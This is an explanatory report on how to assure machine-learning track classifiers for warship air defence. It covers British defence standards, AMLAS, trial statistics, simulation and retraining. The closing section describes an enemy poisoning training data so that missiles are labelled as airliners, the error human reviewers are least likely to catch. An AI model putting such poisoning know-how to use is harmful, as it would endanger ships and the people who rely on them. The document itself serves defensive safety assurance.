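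Like the American standard, 00-056 ranks procedures, such as an officer's duty to check each recommendation, below engineering measures. The British standard also covers a system's effectiveness and reliability where a failure puts lives at risk. A British safety case should therefore include the danger of missing a missile, which doesn't fit well within the American definition of a mishap.

Software has its own standard, 00-055, the Ministry of Defence's *Requirements for Safety of Programmable Elements (PE) in Defence Systems* (2021). The ministry's *Software and Programmable Hardware* (2026), a code of practice for munitions, lists the standard's six objectives. Engineers must define what the software has to do for safety, preserve the intent of those requirements when breaking them into more detailed ones, and demonstrate that the software meets them. They must also deal with any hazardous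 behaviour, establish a level of confidence that matches the risk, and address software that adapts. A body independent of the designers must then evaluate the result.

### What changes when software learns

In older software, an engineer can trace a requirement to the code. If the requirement is to fire only at tracks faster than 500 knots, some line in the program compares a track's speed with 500. A neural network may contain millions of numbers adjusted during training, and none of them represents that limit. JSP 936 acknowledges that the trail from requirement to code is "often lost" in such networks. Standard 00-056 allows other arguments in place of that trail, and JSP 936 asks engineers to demonstrate that the training method and data together achieve what the requirement intended.

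The data therefore partly take the place of a written specification. If a thousand recordings of business jets are labelled "military aircraft", the model will learn that mistake, just as a programmer would follow a wrong instruction. A reviewer might spot one wrong sentence in a specification, but is much less likely to notice a thousand wrong labels among a million.

A learned model can also fail in conditions missing from its training data. On the morning the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, the atmosphere was carrying radio signals unusually far. A classifier trained only on data from the North Atlantic might have seen no examples of such conditions, and could still give an answer with high confidence. JSP 936 requires engineers to demonstrate that a system behaves safely outside its operational design domain, but says they are unlikely to identify every possible input there.

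The Ministry's munitions code warns that tests can reveal faults but can't show that none remain, so it relies on a rigorous development process. JSP 936 accepts that it may be impossible to explain an individual decision by a learned model, and calls testing "critically important". The Ministry therefore relies more on testing for learned models, because their development process reveals less about how they will behave. There may be no better option, but the number and realism of the tests matter far more for these models than for a rule that anyone can read.

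### Building the argument stage by stage

Engineers can build the missing part of the safety case with AMLAS, a method from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, each of which ends with a written argument. The method mainly suits models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use. A hypothetical classifier that labels air tracks as airliner, military aircraft, missile or unknown would be one example.

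In the first stage, engineers decide how much of the ship's safety depends on the classifier. Suppose the ship must not engage more than one airliner in a million because of a labelling error. If the other safeguards catch 999 of every 1,000 such errors, the classifier may mislabel one airliner in 1,000. But if automation bias and a shared IFF fault mean that the safeguards catch only nine in ten, it may mislabel just one in 100,000. Hawkins and colleagues ask engineers to consider automation bias when making this decision.

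In the second stage, engineers turn that allowance into measurable requirements. In the York guidance's example, a car must detect pedestrians 50 metres ahead, and this becomes a limit on how much larger than the pedestrian the software's bounding box may be. For air tracks, one requirement might be that the classifier labels no more than one airliner in 1,000 as military or as a missile, within ten seconds of the track forming. Another might require it to meet the same limit when altitude data are missing or the transponder is silent.

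The third stage deals with data. JSP 936 requires separate sets for training the model, for the developers' own tests and for verification by a different team. Engineers should divide the recordings by flight, because dividing them by radar sweep would put nearly identical moments from the same flight in all three sets, and the model would seem to recognise aircraft that it had only memorised. Hostile tracks are so rare that engineers may need to include a higher proportion of them than a ship would meet. This helps the model learn to recognise missiles but also makes it overestimate how common they are, so engineers have to correct its probabilities before an officer relies on them.

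In the fourth step, the developers train the model and record why they chose its design and where they set its thresholds. A lower threshold for "missile" catches more missiles but also mislabels more airliners as missiles, so setting it is a safety decision as well as a technical one. If the model is right 99.9 per cent of the time on its training data but 97 per cent on the developers' test data, it has probably been fitted too closely to details that don't carry over to new aircraft.

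Verification, the fifth stage, uses data that the developers have not seen. The team should report results separately for each type of aircraft, sea area and kind of weather, because a good average can hide a condition in which the classifier often fails. If the team finds such a condition, the engineers return to an earlier stage, perhaps to collect more recordings or change the requirement.

The last stage is to install the classifier in the combat system and test it there. On USS Gettysburg, IFF replies could appear where an aircraft used to be. A classifier trained only on correctly matched replies might do well in every laboratory test and still fail on that ship. Integration tests should therefore include late, missing and misplaced data, and check that the classifier returns "unknown" when the data are insufficient.

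*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a real component and presents a complete safety case for software that detects pedestrians for a car's emergency brake. The process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence. The example shows that the method is workable, but a navy cannot record as many attacking missiles as it needs, as a carmaker can with pedestrians.

AMLAS also takes the acceptable level of risk as given, and it covers only the learned component, so even an excellent argument about a ship's classifier would not show that the ship's displays are clear or its rules of engagement sensible. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) argues that engineers still have gaps to close before they can show that AI-based autonomous systems are as dependable as conventional safety-critical ones.

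### Three thousand trials without an error

If a classifier makes an error with probability p in each engagement, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that p is below 1 in 1,000, engineers need enough trials that a classifier with exactly that error rate would pass only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − 0.001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

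One error during testing raises the number of trials required to about 4,740, and two raise it to about 6,300. If the first stage of AMLAS had allowed only one error in 100,000, the team would need about 300,000 trials without an error. If the team overestimates how many errors officers catch, it can therefore end up doing only a hundredth of the testing the ship needs.

Software that exceeds the requirement can easily fail this test. A classifier with a true error rate of 1 in 2,000, half the maximum allowed, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 2,995 trials without an error. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74 per cent. Developers who want a high chance of passing need either a classifier much better than required or many more trials.

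The trials must also be independent. Three thousand tracks cut from 30 flights share the same 30 aircraft, crews and days of weather. If the classifier gets either all or none of each flight's tracks right, the team effectively has 30 trials, which show only that the error rate is below about 10 per cent.

Even 3,000 independent trials can miss a dangerous weakness. Suppose 1 per cent of engagements take place in unusual atmospheric conditions. The classifier is wrong 9 per cent of the time in those conditions and never wrong otherwise. Its overall error rate is 0.9 in 1,000, which meets the requirement. But on a ship that spends a month in those conditions, it would be wrong in about one in 11 engagements. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000 in each of ten separate conditions, the team would need about 30,000 trials.

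A navy can observe this many airliners by running the classifier in the background on a ship while engineers compare its labels with flight records. At 40 airliners a day, one ship would collect 3,000 in 75 days, although many would be the same aircraft on the same routes. No navy can collect data on 3,000 real missile attacks. It can therefore obtain good evidence on how often the classifier calls an airliner a missile, but much weaker evidence on how often it calls a missile an airliner.

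JSP 936 offers another standard, showing that the AI is "globally at least equivalent" to whatever it replaces. This is more practical where nobody knows present crews' error rate to the nearest 1 in 1,000. But "globally" allows a gain in one place to offset a loss in another. Suppose crews miss 20 missiles in 1,000 and misidentify one airliner in 1,000, while the classifier misses five missiles and misidentifies three airliners. The Navy might reasonably call that an improvement. But its sailors would get the benefit while airline passengers bore the added risk, so the safety case should report the two rates separately.

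### Simulations and live firings

A live firing tests the real radar, missile and crew together, but a navy can afford few of them. If ten out of ten firings succeed, the navy can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below 26 per cent. A simulator can run 100,000 engagements, including raids and unlucky coincidences that no test range would permit. If the classifier makes no errors in them, the navy can say with the same confidence that its error rate in simulation is below about 1 in 33,000.

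The result applies to real engagements only as far as the simulator resembles them. Suppose the simulator gets something important wrong, such as how a missile's radar echo fades near the waves, in 1 per cent of real engagements, and the classifier fails in half of those. The true error rate is then at least 1 in 200, and another million simulated runs would not reveal it. JSP 936 requires engineers to analyse the differences between the test environment and the real one. It also warns that a model may respond to features of artificial data that a person would not notice.

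Live firings are more useful for checking the simulator than for counting successes. Each one yields thousands of radar measurements, which engineers can compare with the simulator's predictions for the same flight. If the real echoes are noisier or the track forms two seconds later, engineers can correct the simulator before relying on its results. Ten firings may be enough to expose such errors, though they are too few to estimate the failure rate well. They will not show how an enemy's missile differs from the practice target.

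### Retraining aboard ship

In 2026 the US Navy announced the Data Edge Collection Kit, which is to gather data aboard ships for retraining models. This could address one weakness of learned software, because the new data would come from the ships' own sensors, in the seas where crews use the software. But retraining adjusts the numbers inside the model, and a change that improves its answers on drones may alter its answers on airliners. If the old model passed a test, that is therefore only weak evidence that the new one would pass.

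JSP 936 requires tests of both new and existing behaviour after each update, partly to detect "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses something it had learned. Standard 00-056 requires the contractor to update the hazard analysis and review the safety case. Applied to a classifier of air tracks, the British rules suggest different work for different changes:

| Change | What to check again |
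|---|---|
| More recordings from the same sensors and regions | All the verification tests, and every recorded track on which the old and new models disagree |
| New radar, processor or combat-system software | Performance on the new equipment, including late and missing data |
| New region or type of aircraft | The operational design domain, the data requirements and the hazard analysis |
| Permission to fire where the software only recommended before | Human control, accountability, the risk rating and the approval |

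Comparing the two models on old recordings is easy and informative. If they disagree on 50 of 100,000 tracks, experts can look at all 50 and decide which model was right. The comparison will miss mistakes that both models make, so the team still needs fresh recordings.

Frequent retraining also makes it more likely that a version will pass by luck. A classifier with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 5 per cent chance of passing the 2,995-trial test. If developers produce 20 such versions and test each on fresh data, the chance that at least one will pass is 64 per cent. Reusing the same verification data does not solve the problem, because developers gradually learn which changes improve the score. The safety case should therefore report every version the team tested, including the failures.

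Labels may be the hardest part of collecting data at sea. If engineers take them from the crew's decisions, the model will learn the crew's mistakes. A ship's log might record a friendly jet as a cruise missile, which is what Gettysburg's crew believed it was at the time. If the crew accepted a wrong label from the old model, the new model would learn that error too. A model trained on data from a ship with faulty IFF would learn that friendly aircraft often fail to reply, which would stop being true once the Navy repaired the fault. Someone with better information has to check the labels ashore before any retraining.

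JSP 936 calls for a new ethical risk assessment when a material change in scope or outputs suggests that the overall risk has changed, but an update does not automatically require new approval. A programme could treat each monthly update as immaterial, although after twelve updates the model might behave very differently from the one officials approved. Comparing each new version with the last approved model, as well as with its immediate predecessor, would show how much its behaviour had changed since approval.

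### American tests and civil aviation

The American directive on autonomous weapons also requires tests after changes and adds specific duties for AI. Neither the directive nor JSP 936 sets a number of trials. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes that the US Department of Defense use something closer to a British safety case. Programmes would prepare for assurance, establish it and then maintain it while the system is in use. They would make explicit claims about the system and support them with evidence, from the origin of training data to cybersecurity tests. The proposal does not bind programmes, but its final phase suits retrained models better than a single approval before fielding.

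Civil aviation has moved cautiously, starting with software that assists people. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency as the agency's first usable guidance for machine learning in this assisting role. A rough equivalent in air defence would be a threat list beside an officer's normal displays, not software that fires by itself. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aircraft, set up a joint effort in 2019 to produce a fuller standard for machine learning.

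That work matters to British warships because 00-055 lets a supplier build weapon software to a civil standard. The Ministry has approved three, including DO-178C, the usual standard for aircraft software. All three predate the present use of machine learning and rely heavily on tracing requirements to the finished design. A supplier of a learned classifier must therefore make its own argument for what the standards don't cover, perhaps using AMLAS, and an independent evaluator must judge that argument without an established example for comparison. An aviation standard for machine learning would give both of them such an example, though airliners don't face opponents who try to deceive their software.

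### Human review in place of testing

One objection to relying on human review is that it gives a programme less reason to spend money on securing and testing the model. The approval ratings in JSP 936 make this possible because they are based on the assumption that the safeguards work.

JSP 936 treats human review as one safeguard among several. It also requires limits on where and how the AI operates, monitoring in service, protection of the training data, and analysis of how an enemy might deceive the model. It forbids using AI where the remaining uncertainty is too great. The argument for this approach is that no single safeguard has to be perfect if the others are likely to catch what it misses, and that demanding a perfect classifier would deprive crews of an imperfect one that makes fewer mistakes than they do.

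This is a good answer if the safeguards are independent and someone has measured them. It works better when the classifier mistakes an airliner for a missile, because the track rises to the top of the list, where an officer can question it. If the classifier labels a missile as an airliner, the track drops to the bottom and the officer has no recommendation to review. An enemy who tampered with the training data would aim for this second error, for example by making missiles with a certain flight pattern look like airliners. Officers are least likely to catch that error, and navies have the fewest real examples of it for testing.
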